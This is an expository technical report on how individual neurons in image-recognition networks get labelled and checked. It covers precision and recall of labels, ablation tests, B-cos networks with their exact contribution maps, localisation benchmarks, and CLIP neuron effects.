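# Automatic descriptions of individual neurons in vision networks: how they are made, how robust they are and how they are checked

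## What a neuron is and what a description of it claims

An image-recognition network is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and computes a score for each of a set of categories, such as "school bus" or "Monarch butterfly". Training adjusts the network's millions of numerical weights until the scores agree with the right answers on a large set of example pictures. Thousands of small computing units called neurons, arranged in layers, turn the pixels into scores, and some of them respond to things that people can name. In early layers these tend to be edges, curves and patches of colour, while in later layers they can be wheels, dog heads or airplanes.

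A description, or label, of a neuron is a word, formula or sentence that states what the neuron responds to. At first, researchers wrote labels by hand after looking at pictures. Automatic methods go back at least to 2017 and Network Dissection, which matches neurons to a fixed list of concepts. A concept is any property of images that people can name, such as "wheel", "striped" or "red". Language models now write whole sentences about single neurons.

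### From pixels to activations

AlexNet, a 2012 network that served for much of the early work, is small enough to walk through. A picture enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A neuron in the first layer has a block of weights that covers 11 by 11 pixels in all three colours, so 363 weights. It multiplies the pixel values under the block by the weights, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. That last step is a non-linearity known as ReLU. For neuron $k$ at image position $p$:

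$$a_k(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_i w_{k,i}\, x_i(p)\Big)$$

The $x_i(p)$ are the input values under the block at that position, the $w_{k,i}$ are the weights and $b_k$ is the bias. The output $a_k(p)$ is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" or "is active" when this number is high. For a given picture, each ReLU either passes its sum through or sets it to zero, so the whole chain of layers, apart from the biases, acts on that picture like a single matrix (a dynamic linear map).

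The same block of weights slides across the whole picture, so one neuron produces a grid of activations, called its activation map. In convolutional networks, which consist mostly of such sliding blocks, researchers also call the neuron a channel and count each block once. Published neuron counts can therefore differ greatly. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) gives AlexNet 650,000 neurons, a figure that evidently includes every image position separately. The two AlexNet versions used in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) have 1,152 and 1,376 channels in their five convolutional layers.

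The second layer does the same arithmetic on the first layer's maps instead of the three colours, and so on through later layers. Occasional pooling layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small window. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the picture that can affect one of its activations. It measures 11 by 11 pixels in AlexNet's first layer and grows with depth, because each activation depends on a neighbourhood of activations in the layer before, each of which depends on its own neighbourhood. Later neurons can therefore respond to larger things. AlexNet ends in three fully connected layers, whose neurons take in every value from the layer before and give one activation per picture instead of a map. The last of these layers has 1,000 neurons, one per category, and a final function (softmax) turns their outputs into probabilities.

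*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports wheel detectors in the later layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional network. It also describes a car neuron that responds to wheels at the bottom of its input window and car windows at the top. A neuron labelled "wheel" is therefore a realistic example, and this report uses it from here on.

Vision transformers, the other main family, cut the picture into square patches (a 224-pixel picture with 16-pixel patches gives 196 of them), turn each patch into a list of numbers, and pass these lists through alternating attention and MLP blocks (*Vision Transformer Visualization*, 2022). *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) stresses that only attention moves information between patches, while the MLP blocks process each patch on its own. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and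 colleagues (2026) define a neuron in these networks as one hidden unit of an MLP block, whose value is a weighted sum of the numbers for one patch, plus a bias, passed through the non-linearity. Each neuron has one value per patch, and these values form a map much like a channel's.

Despite this resemblance, a bright spot over a wheel is weaker evidence in a transformer than in a convolutional network that the wheel's pixels caused it. A convolutional channel's weights span a neighbourhood of fixed size, and nothing outside its receptive field can affect it. In a transformer, the neuron's weights cover a single patch, but attention may already have mixed in information from anywhere in the picture.

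### Getting from activations to a label

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run a set of images, called the probing dataset, through the network and record the neuron's activations. The images or image regions that activate the neuron most strongly are its exemplars. Hernandez and colleagues keep 15 images per neuron and mark the regions where the activation exceeds the neuron's 99th percentile. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) likewise sets the cut-off so that a neuron counts as active at 1% of all image positions. If the marked regions all show wheels, "wheel" is a natural label for the neuron.

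People or a model such as CLIP can label the pictures that contain a wheel. CLIP is trained on pairs of images and texts and places both in one vector space. A picture of a wheel and the words "a wheel" are close together in that space, so the closeness of the two vectors serves as an estimate of how well the words fit the picture. This lets a method score any phrase without a labelled dataset. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) list several labelling methods that use CLIP this way. They use a similar model, SigLIP, to guess which pictures contain a concept before they pay people to check.

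### Four things "wheel" might mean

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes that a description of a neuron should approximate the function from input to activation, telling a reader which inputs activate the neuron strongly and which do not. By this standard, the label "wheel" claims both that wheels activate the neuron strongly and that other inputs do not. Readers commonly take the label to imply two further claims.

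- Recall: the neuron fires on wheels. As a number, this is the share of wheel pictures on which it is active, $P(\text{active} \mid \text{wheel})$.
- Precision, or selectivity: it fires on little else. This is the share of wheels among the pictures that activate it, $P(\text{wheel} \mid \text{active})$.
- Invariance: its response stays the same when the wheel changes colour, size or pose.
- Causal role: the network uses the activation to recognise things that have wheels, so changing the activation changes the result.

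(The first two names are a trap. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng treat the label as the prediction and the neuron's firing as the truth, which swaps the two words: their "recall" is precision in the sense above.)

None of these claims follows from the others. Four imaginary neurons, each satisfying only one claim, illustrate this. Suppose that the later layers give the first three neurons weights close to zero, and that nearly every wheel in the probing dataset faces the camera.

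| What the neuron responds to | Recall | Precision | Invariance | Causal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that looks like a disc, including plates and clocks | high | low | no: silent when the wheel turns edge-on | none |
| Red bicycle wheels from the side, at one size | low | high | no | none |
| Mud, on wheels or on boots | low | low | yes: a muddy wheel can change colour, size and pose | none |
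| Tarmac | low | low | no | yes: it helps the network recognise cars |

Precision and recall can differ widely in real networks too. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded AlexNet's activations on the 721,536 pictures that it classified correctly. One neuron in the first fully connected layer had Monarch butterflies in 59 of its 60 top pictures, a precision of 0.98. Judged by those pictures alone, it looks like a butterfly detector. But the set held 1,241 Monarchs, so recall at that cut-off was about 0.05, and 72 Monarch pictures did not activate the neuron at all. Lowering the cut-off caught more Monarchs but greatly reduced precision. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, they found that over 99% of the pictures that passed showed something else. Only about one picture in 580 is of a Monarch,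 so even a small share of the other pictures outnumbers them.

Gale and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere; they do not conclude that it is meaningless. AlexNet is old, but the problem lies in the procedure. Exemplars show what is present when the neuron fires hardest, which is a matter of precision, but they don't show the wheels or butterflies that did not activate the neuron.

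A broader label can raise precision but lower recall. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng imagine six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on the dogs and the cat. The label "dog" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.67, while "animal" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5. Only "pet" is perfect on both. Checking recall alone can therefore let through labels that are too narrow, and checking precision alone can let through labels that are too broad.

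Even if a description scored perfectly on both, other descriptions might fit equally well. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that one image region fits several meanings: where a person sees a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Similarly, if every dark ring around a bright hub in the probing dataset is a wheel, no statistic computed on that dataset can distinguish between "wheel" and "dark ring around a bright hub". Polysemantic neurons fail on precision in a different way, by responding to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

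High recall can also hide a lack of invariance, because recall is an average over the dataset. If 95% of the wheels in it are black and upright, a neuron that detects all of those and no others still has a recall of 0.95. To test invariance, researchers change one property at a time and measure the response. Olah and colleagues did this for neurons that detect curves. As they rotated images that activated one of these neurons, it gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. Invariance therefore can't be assumed, but InceptionV1 does contain some invariant neurons, and the same researchers traced how the network builds one. Over several layers, separate chains of neurons detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads and inhibit each other, and a later neuron combines them to respond to both.

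Establishing a neuron's causal role requires intervention, because activations alone don't show what later layers do with them. Bau and colleagues asked whether a neuron's match with trees was a spurious correlation or part of how the network works. They tested this by ablation, here forcing a neuron's output to zero. In a scene-classification network, they ablated the twenty neurons in one layer that mattered most for "ski resort", the top four of which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes fell nearly to chance, while its accuracy over all scenes hardly changed.

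That is good evidence that the network relies on those neurons as a group, but not that it relies on every neuron with a neat label. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) review ablation studies in which the neurons most selective for one class mattered no more to the network than unselective ones. They also warn against reading too much into such results. Their earlier paper, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), gives one reason, which is that a network may hold copies of a property in several neurons, so removing any single one shows little effect. If the network can lose a "wheel" neuron without harm, that neuron may be useless, or another may duplicate it. Conversely, removing the tarmac neuron in the table would make the network worse at recognising cars, which a careless reader could take as support for the label "wheel".

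### Why people want labels, and why software writes them

A network can reach the right answer for a bad reason. For example, it might recognise ambulances by the lettering on their sides and fail on one without lettering. Descriptions of neurons can help people find such spurious cues. Hernandez and colleagues used them to look for text-sensitive neurons in a classifier whose training pictures contained text that correlated with the categories, and deleting those neurons made the classifier more robust. They also used descriptions to audit networks trained on pictures with blurred faces and find neurons that respond to human faces.

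The two uses require different claims to be true. Deleting a neuron helps only if the network relies on it, and is safe only if the neuron does little beyond what its description says. The auditor doesn't need proof that the neuron has a causal role and can tolerate it missing some faces, but a "face" neuron that fires on any pale oval causes a false alarm.

Describing neurons by hand does not scale. To train their labelling system, Hernandez and colleagues had three people describe each of about 20,000 neurons. The vision models that Dravid and colleagues examined in 2026 have between 40,000 and 600,000 neurons each. Checking labels properly costs even more than writing them. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people judge one description against every picture in a probing dataset costs about $600. At that rate, checking one label per neuron in the smallest of those models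 would cost about $24 million. Software removes most of the expense, but it will produce a label for any neuron it is given. Dravid and colleagues write that most neurons in today's large models are not easily interpretable.

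## Reading a neuron through the linear map that produces it

An activation map shows where in a picture a neuron is active, but not which pixels produced the activation or how much each contributed. For most image networks, this can be calculated from the dynamic linear map, the matrix that is equivalent to the network on a single picture, apart from its biases. Each neuron has a row in that matrix, with a weight for every pixel. A visible wheel in the row of a "wheel" neuron would support the label better than a bright spot on an activation map, but in ordinary networks the rows mostly look like noise. B-cos networks, introduced in 2022, use a different kind of neuron whose rows are meant to be readable.

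### ReLU networks: exact but unreadable

Take a toy network with two pixels as input, two hidden neurons and one output neuron:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad y=2h_1+3h_2$$

On the input $(3,4)$, the first hidden neuron outputs 5, the second outputs 0, and $y=10$. Because the second neuron contributes nothing, the network computes $y=2x_1+2x_2-4$, so the row for $y$ is $(2,2)$ and the constant is $-4$. On the input $(4,3)$, both hidden neurons are active and the same network computes $y=5x_1-x_2-4=13$, so the row is $(5,-1)$.

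Every ReLU network has this form, however large it is:

$$y(x)=W(x)\,x+b(x)$$

$W(x)$ is the dynamic linear map and $b(x)$ collects the effects of the biases. With $b(x)$ included, the map is, strictly speaking, affine. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, note that in a ReLU network $W(x)$ equals the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. Standard software computes a gradient in a single backward pass through the network, so computing a row of $W(x)$ is exact and takes little compute.

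The row rarely resembles anything recognizable, and a single linear neuron shows part of the reason. Suppose that the signal changes only the first of two pixels, while a varying background adds the same amount to both. To measure the signal without interference from the background, the neuron has to subtract the second pixel from the first, so its weights must be $(1,-1)$. The signal itself looks like $(1,0)$; the second weight is there only to cancel the background. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, give such distractors as a reason not to expect a linear classifier's weights to look like what it detects. A deep network multiplies many layers of such weights together, which presumably makes the row even harder to recognize.

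### The B-cos transform

In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) changed what the neuron computes. An ordinary neuron's weighted sum is the product of the length of the weight vector, the length of the input vector, and the cosine of the angle between them.

$$w^{T}x=\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos(x,w)$$

The cosine is 1 when the weights and the input point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A B-cos neuron first scales its weights to length 1 (written $\hat w$) and then raises the cosine to a power $B$, keeping its sign:

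$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\|x\|\,|\cos(x,w)|^{B}\,\operatorname{sign}(\cos(x,w))$$

With $B=1$ this is an ordinary weighted sum with unit-length weights. The large image models use $B=2$.

The input $x=(3,4)$ has length 5, and the cosine of the angle between it and the weights $w=(1,0)$ is $3/5=0.6$. An ordinary neuron would output 3, while the B-cos neuron with $B=2$ outputs $5\cdot 0.36=1.8$. If the weights are instead $(0.6,0.8)$, which point the same way as the input, the cosine is 1 and the B-cos neuron outputs 5.

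No B-cos neuron can output more than 5 on this input, because the cosine never exceeds 1. An ordinary neuron can raise its output by increasing the size of its weights, but a B-cos neuron has to align them better with the input. A higher power $B$ lowers the output more when alignment is poor. At a cosine of 0.6, the neuron reaches 60% of its maximum with $B=1$, 36% with $B=2$ and 22% with $B=3$. If training rewards large outputs, it therefore pushes the weights to resemble the inputs that should activate the neuron.

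So that training rewards large outputs, Böhle and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question and falls as the score of the right category rises. The network can reach its maximum output only if every layer reaches its own, so training also pushes hidden neurons toward large outputs. The 2022 paper shows this with two small classification problems that share one cluster of points but differ in where the other class lies. With $B=1$, the best weights for the shared cluster differed greatly between the two problems, but with large $B$ they pointed at the cluster in both, so the position of the other class no longer affected them.

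The bound on the output may matter less than this argument suggests. Arya and colleagues observe that later B-cos models contain normalisation layers, which rescale a neuron's output, so the length of its weights cancels out wherever such a layer follows. They stopped scaling the weights to unit length and still got consistently good results, though they kept $B$ at 2. The 2022 experiments varied $B$ on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. A higher $B$ made the rows look more like the objects and concentrated them better on the right part of the picture, but accuracy fell from 93.8% at $B=1.25$ to 92.4% at $B=2.5$.

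### From one neuron to a whole network

The transform can also be written as a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\big(|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w\big)^{T}x$$

In the example the factor in front of $\hat w$ is 0.6, so the row is $(0.6,0)$, and multiplying it by $(3,4)$ gives 1.8 again. A layer of B-cos neurons stacks such rows into a matrix $\tilde W(a)$, where $a$ is the layer's input. The next layer multiplies the result by its own matrix, and so on. A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so everything up to layer $l$ collapses into one:

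$$W_{1\to l}(x)=\tilde W_l(a_l)\cdots\tilde W_2(a_2)\,\tilde W_1(x)$$

Here $a_j$ is the input to layer $j$. Multiplying $W_{1\to l}(x)$ by the image $x$ gives the exact activations of layer $l$, and multiplying only row $n$ by $x$ gives the activation of neuron $n$. In a convolutional network, the matrix has one row for each neuron at each image position.

Adding a second layer to the example shows how the layers collapse into one linear map. The first layer has two neurons, with weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. For the input $(3,4)$, they output 1.8 and 3.2, and the layer's matrix has 0.6 and 0.8 on its diagonal. One neuron in the second layer has weights $(0.6,0.8)$. The cosine between these weights and $(1.8,3.2)$ is about 0.991, so the neuron's activation is about 3.61 and its row, in terms of the first layer's outputs, is about $(0.595,0.793)$. Multiplying this row by the first layer's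 matrix gives the neuron's row in terms of pixels, about $(0.36,0.63)$. Applying that row to $(3,4)$ gives the same activation, about 3.61.

The whole matrix would be enormous, so instead of building it, software runs a backward pass from the neuron of interest to the pixels and holds the cosine factors fixed. The result therefore differs from the gradient, whereas in a ReLU network the two would be the same.

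### Contribution maps and colour pictures

Multiplying each weight in a row by the matching input value gives that value's contribution to the activation. For neuron $j$ in layer $l$:

$$s_j^l(x)=\big[W_{1\to l}(x)\big]_j^{T}\odot x$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. In the one-neuron example, $(0.6,0)\odot(3,4)=(1.8,0)$, so the first pixel accounts for the whole activation. In the two-layer example, the contributions are about 1.07 and 2.54. For a real picture, adding the contributions of the colour channels at each pixel gives a contribution map. The map is complete, meaning its entries sum to the activation. If a "wheel" neuron had an activation of 10, its map might assign 7 to the rim and hub, 4 to the road and $-1$ to the rest of the scene.

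The contribution map improves on the activation map, especially in transformers, because it traces information back through the attention layers to the pixels.

B-cos networks also need a different way of encoding colour. In the usual encoding a black pixel is $(0,0,0)$, and since a contribution is a weight times an input value, black pixels can never contribute anything. A network trained to produce large outputs would favour bright regions. Böhle and colleagues therefore give each pixel six values:

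$$[\,r,\;g,\;b,\;1-r,\;1-g,\;1-b\,]$$

The six values for each pixel always add up to 3, so a black tyre can contribute as much as a white wall. They also give every colour its own direction, so the weights at a pixel can be turned back into a colour. With three values the colour would be ambiguous, because alignment pressure makes the weights copy the direction of the input but not its length, and an almost black pixel, $(0.001,0,0)$, has the same direction as a pure red one, $(1,0,0)$.

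To draw a row as a picture, Böhle and colleagues keep only the pixels whose total contribution is positive. They rescale each pair of weights, such as those for $r$ and $1-r$, to sum to 1. For example, weights of 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, which gives the pixel a red level of 0.75. The length of the weight vector sets the pixel's opacity. The picture can look like a cut-out of the original photograph, although it consists of weights. It leaves out every pixel that lowered the activation, so finding out what suppresses a neuron requires the contribution map.

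The colour encoding alone doesn't make the rows legible. Arya and colleagues showed how to rewrite the first layer of an ordinary trained network so that it accepts six channels and computes exactly what it did before. Their method halves each weight for the original three colours and gives the three new channels the negatives of those halved weights. The rows of ordinary networks can then be drawn in colour too, but they remain hard to interpret.

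### Normalisation layers and attention

The large networks in the 2022 paper had no ReLU, max pooling or normalisation layers. Instead, each neuron's output was the larger of two B-cos transforms. The 2023 extension restores normalisation and adds attention, which most modern vision networks need.

A normalisation layer subtracts a mean from its input, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Dividing by the standard deviation is not linear, but for a given picture it is just multiplication by a number, so it can be included in the matrix. The learned constant can't be included, so Böhle and colleagues delete it. They also delete the mean subtraction from batch normalisation, because after training the mean is a stored average, which acts as another constant. Layer normalisation computes its mean from the current picture, and subtracting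 such a mean is linear, so it can stay.

Attention is already close to the required form. If $X$ holds the vectors for all patches of a picture, an attention layer computes

$$\text{Att}(X)=A(X)\,V\,X$$

The matrix $V$ is fixed after training, and $A(X)$ holds the attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on every other patch. For a given picture, $A(X)V$ is an ordinary matrix. Böhle and colleagues replaced only the layer's final projection with a B-cos transform, because leaving the other steps unchanged gave the best results.

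Positional encodings are harder to deal with. A transformer has no built-in record of where a patch came from, so designers add a learned vector to each patch to mark its position. The contribution of these vectors to an activation can't be attributed to any pixel, so the pixel contributions in a B-cos transformer need not sum to the activation. Böhle and colleagues report that this did not hurt the interpretability of the maps in their experiments, and they leave a design without such encodings to future work.

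### Accuracy, localisation and cost

Böhle and colleagues compare maps between networks with the grid pointing game. They paste nine pictures, each of a different category, into a 3×3 grid, choosing pictures that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence. For each category, they compute the contribution map of its score and measure the share of positive contributions that falls in that category's cell. A map that spread its contributions evenly would score 11%. For transformers they use 2×2 grids, where an even spread would score 25%. They repeat this on 500 grids.

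The table gives results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. "With stem" means that four convolutional layers precede the transformer.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | B-cos accuracy | B-cos localisation | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 90.2% | 3×3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 92.1% | 3×3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny (long training) | 82.5% | 77.5% | 69.6% | 3×3 |
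| ViT-Tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.8% | 2×2 |
| ViT-Base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 2×2 |
| ViT-Base with stem | 76.8% | 77.1% | 86.5% | 2×2 |

The older convolutional networks lose little accuracy. The smallest transformer loses a lot, as does ConvNeXt, whose training recipe other researchers had tuned specifically for the ordinary version. Adding convolutional layers at the start helps transformers in both respects. Böhle and colleagues suggest that attention then works on more meaningful patches and is less likely to mix unrelated patches that look alike.

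Integrated Gradients, a common method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual picture, scored about 27% on the ordinary ResNet-50 and about 58% on the B-cos version. The B-cos network's own map scored 90.2%. GradCAM, another common method, also did well, but it explains only part of the network and gives much coarser maps.

The grid pointing game tests maps for the scores of whole categories, not for the activations of hidden neurons, so its results are only indirect evidence about a "wheel" neuron's map. It also rewards maps for placing evidence where a person expects it, which may not be where the network found it. If a network took a little evidence for "school bus" from the neighbouring picture of a lemon, a faithful map would show this and score lower, as Böhle and colleagues acknowledge. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) similarly distinguishes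 plausibility, which is agreement with a known reason, from faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model computed. The game mostly measures plausibility, so a high score shows that B-cos maps are easy to read, while the case for their faithfulness rests on the algebra.

According to the 2022 paper, the extra scaling made training and inference up to 60% slower than in ordinary networks of the same size. Training from scratch is the larger obstacle, since few people can afford to retrain a big model just to read its rows. Arya and colleagues therefore convert existing networks. They set $B$ to 2, delete the biases and continue training until the network has adjusted. Averaged over twelve architectures, the converted networks were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch and reached the same accuracy 5.2 times faster, though the two largest transformers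 with stems gained nothing. Conversion can lower accuracy, as it did for a ResNet-50 that started from especially well-trained weights and fell from 80.9% to 77.3%.

### How faithful the maps are

Completeness alone is a weak guarantee. In the one-neuron example, the row $(0,0.45)$ would also produce 1.8 on the input $(3,4)$, but it would credit the second pixel, to which the neuron gives no weight. The B-cos row $(0.6,0)$ is a better explanation because it consists of weights that the network applied.

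Even so, the contribution map describes only one input. In the same example, the second pixel contributes 0, yet setting it to 0 changes the input to $(3,0)$, which points exactly along the weights, and raises the activation from 1.8 to 3. The pixel had lowered the activation by turning the input away from the weights. This effect comes through the cosine factor, and no pixel's contribution reflects it. Similarly, pixels that determine where a patch attends influence $A(X)$, but the map counts only the pixels whose content passes through. A contribution map therefore shows exactly how an activation adds up on one picture, but it doesn't predict what would happen if someone painted over the wheel.

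Rows in a ReLU network are more stable than rows in a B-cos network. The toy network's row $(2,2)$ is the same for every input that keeps the same hidden neuron active and the other inactive. In a B-cos network with $B$ above 1, any change in the input's direction changes the factors. To learn what a neuron responds to in general, one has to look at its rows on many pictures.

Biases are a more familiar part of the output that the linear map leaves out. Böhle and colleagues trained small B-cos networks with biases on CIFAR-10 and measured how much of the gap between the two highest-scoring categories came from the biases. With batch normalisation or instance normalisation (which standardises each channel of each picture separately), biases accounted for most of the gap, so a map of pixel contributions would have missed the main reason for the decision. With layer normalisation, the biases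 did not seem decisive. Arya and colleagues measured how biases affect localisation. In the grid pointing game, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 21.4%, a converted one that kept its biases scored 47.2%, and a converted one without biases scored 87.6%. The two converted networks had nearly equal accuracy (71.2% with biases and 71.5% without).

A network without bias terms can still learn to produce a constant signal that acts like a bias. Böhle and colleagues found that some B-cos networks used the edges of the picture, which are present in every input, for this purpose. An edge or corner made a large positive contribution to the score of every category, and features of the object then lowered the scores of the wrong categories. The maps showed these contributions correctly, but this meant they showed a bright border instead of the object. Subtracting the average map over all categories made the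 object visible again.

The researchers traced the habit to the training objective, which rewards strongly negative scores for every wrong category. They changed the target for wrong categories from 0 to 1/N, where N is the number of categories. This made zero the best score for a wrong category, and the maps highlighted the objects again. The odd-looking maps had accurately shown an odd strategy, though someone who judged them by their looks might have blamed the explanation method.

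### B-cos models in 2025 and 2026

Newer work extends B-cos networks to other kinds of data, and some of it shows further ways in which an exact map can mislead. One is a grid pattern, which the 2023 paper had already noticed in the rows of B-cos ResNets. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) explains the grid as aliasing, the effect that makes fine stripes shimmer on a screen with too few pixels. Many convolutional networks shrink their activation maps by keeping only every second position. When this sampling is too coarse, it adds a regular pattern to the activations, which then enters the cosine factors and the matrix. The grid is part of the computation, but a radiologist could mistake it for structure in the lung.

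To fix this, they change the network again, blurring the activations or removing their finest detail before shrinking them. On a pneumonia dataset with boxes drawn around the affected areas, this raised the overlap between maps and boxes from 4.7% to about 10% for a B-cos ResNet-50. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the unmodified B-cos network's 80.5%, while the ordinary network reached 83.5%. The maps looked cleaner, but the gain in localisation is less clear, because the share of positive contributions inside the boxes fell slightly for this network, from 24% to 20–21%, and rose for a larger one.

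Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, applied the method to text-to-image diffusion models. The map runs from the words of the prompt to the pixels of the output, and multiplying it by the prompt should reproduce the generated picture, but the result was visibly too dark. A diffusion model also takes a noisy image and a time step as inputs, and these act like biases when the explanation is in terms of the prompt. After the researchers rescaled each pair of colour channels to sum to 1, the reconstruction of one sample closely matched the picture, with a mean squared error of 0.0045. They take this as evidence that the map captures the relevant computation. But the rescaling itself restores the brightness, so the match shows that the map kept the colours in the right proportions, not that it was complete. The generated pictures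 were also worse than those of an ordinary model.

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) converts pre-trained language models into B-cos models and reports explanations as good as those of B-cos models trained from scratch, with much less training. Researchers have also converted CLIP.

Graph networks allow a stricter test. Their input is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms of a molecule, and researchers can construct data in which only certain nodes determine the answer. Groß and colleagues built molecules whose category depends on eight atoms, a ring of six carbons with two halogens attached. They compared these with the eight atoms that had the highest contributions in a B-cos network. The overlap (shared atoms divided by all atoms in either set) was 0.96, against 0.83 for Integrated Gradients on an ordinary network. This still tests plausibility, but the right answer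 no longer depends on where a person would look. B-cos networks can be considerably less accurate than ordinary ones. On a benchmark of chemical compounds tested against lung cancer cells, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.80 to 0.72.

*COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) selects the features in the last layer of a B-cos image network that are most informative about a category. For each feature, it finds the training pictures with the most similar activation and uses the feature's row of the linear map to mark the matching regions in those pictures and the new one. The explanation for "dog" is then a pair of regions, perhaps two ears, and the user has to work out what they have in common.

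Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, question whether neurons are the right units to interpret in a B-cos network. The 2022 paper had presented neurons in layer 87 of a DenseNet that respond to wheels, faces and eyes. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead drew 60 channels at random from early and late layers and compared them with features from a sparse autoencoder, an added component that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Their autoencoder has no biases in its encoder, so each feature still has an exact contribution map. The 38 volunteers in their study found the autoencoder's features far easier to interpret than the B-cos channels.

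An automatic measure supported this result. For each feature, it used another vision model to compare the highlighted image content across pictures, then subtracted the score of a random feature. B-cos channels scored 0.09 and the autoencoder's features scored 0.37. Adding the autoencoder reduced accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. Alignment pressure makes a neuron's row look like parts of the picture, but it evidently doesn't make the neuron respond to the same kind of part every time.

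To test whether the maps help people, the same study had volunteers rate features from their ten top pictures, some with contribution maps and some without. The maps raised the ratings on average, by about half a point out of five for early layers. The gain was 2.5 points for one feature that responds to upward-facing curves, which makes sense because ten photographs that share a small curve have little else in common. However, the published comparison covers features that had scored 2.5 or less without maps. Features picked for low ratings in one group of volunteers would tend to score higher in another group even without maps, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

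## From linear maps to words

Drawing a row of a linear map may produce a picture of a wheel, but a person still has to look at the picture and write "wheel". To automate this step, a method needs a vector that it can compare with words. CLIP represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space, so a method can find the text nearest to an image's vector or to any part of that vector, including the part that a single neuron contributed.

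A neuron's row describes the map from the pixels to the neuron. The neuron also has a column, which is the vector that one unit of its activation adds to the network's output. In CLIP, this vector lies in the space that images share with text.

### What a neuron adds to CLIP's output

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, work out this column for CLIP's vision transformers. These networks keep a running vector for every patch, plus one for an extra "class token" that belongs to no patch. Each attention or MLP block adds its result to these vectors. At the end, a fixed matrix $P$ projects the class token's vector into the shared space. A neuron $n$ in layer $l$ with activation $p_i^{l,n}(I)$ at patch $i$ of picture $I$ adds $p_i^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n}$ to that patch's running vector, where $w^{l,n}$ is a fixed list of weights.

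The neuron affects the output most directly through what it adds to the class token, which then passes straight through $P$. The same researchers had already found that this direct contribution from MLP blocks is nearly the same for every image, so it reveals little about any particular one. Ablating the neuron, here by setting it to its average activation, would include both its direct and indirect effects, but duplicate neurons and later layers can compensate for the loss.

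Gandelsman and colleagues therefore take a route of intermediate length, the second-order effect. It counts what later attention heads copy from the neuron to the class token, and nothing else:

$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h}\;\sum_{i}\big(p_i^{l,n}(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\,\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big)$$

The number $a_i^{l',h}(I)$ is the attention that the class token pays to patch $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l'$, and $W_{VO}^{l',h}$ is the fixed matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies. The first bracket is a number that depends on the picture. The second is a vector that depends only on the weights. Each later head thus gives the neuron one fixed vector, and the picture determines how much of each vector reaches the output. (Layer normalisation rescales these vectors by an amount that varies with the picture and adds terms that are mostly constant. The experiments include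 both.)

Suppose there are only two later heads and the shared space has two axes, one for "wheel" and one for "road". The neuron's fixed vectors are $(1,0)$ through the first head and $(0,1)$ through the second, and its activation is 4 on a wheel patch and 0 elsewhere. If the heads attend to that patch with weights 0.5 and 0.25, the effect is $(2,1)$, which is mostly "wheel". In another picture, the activation is again 4 but the attention weights are 0.1 and 0.5, so the effect is $(0.4,2)$, which is mostly "road".

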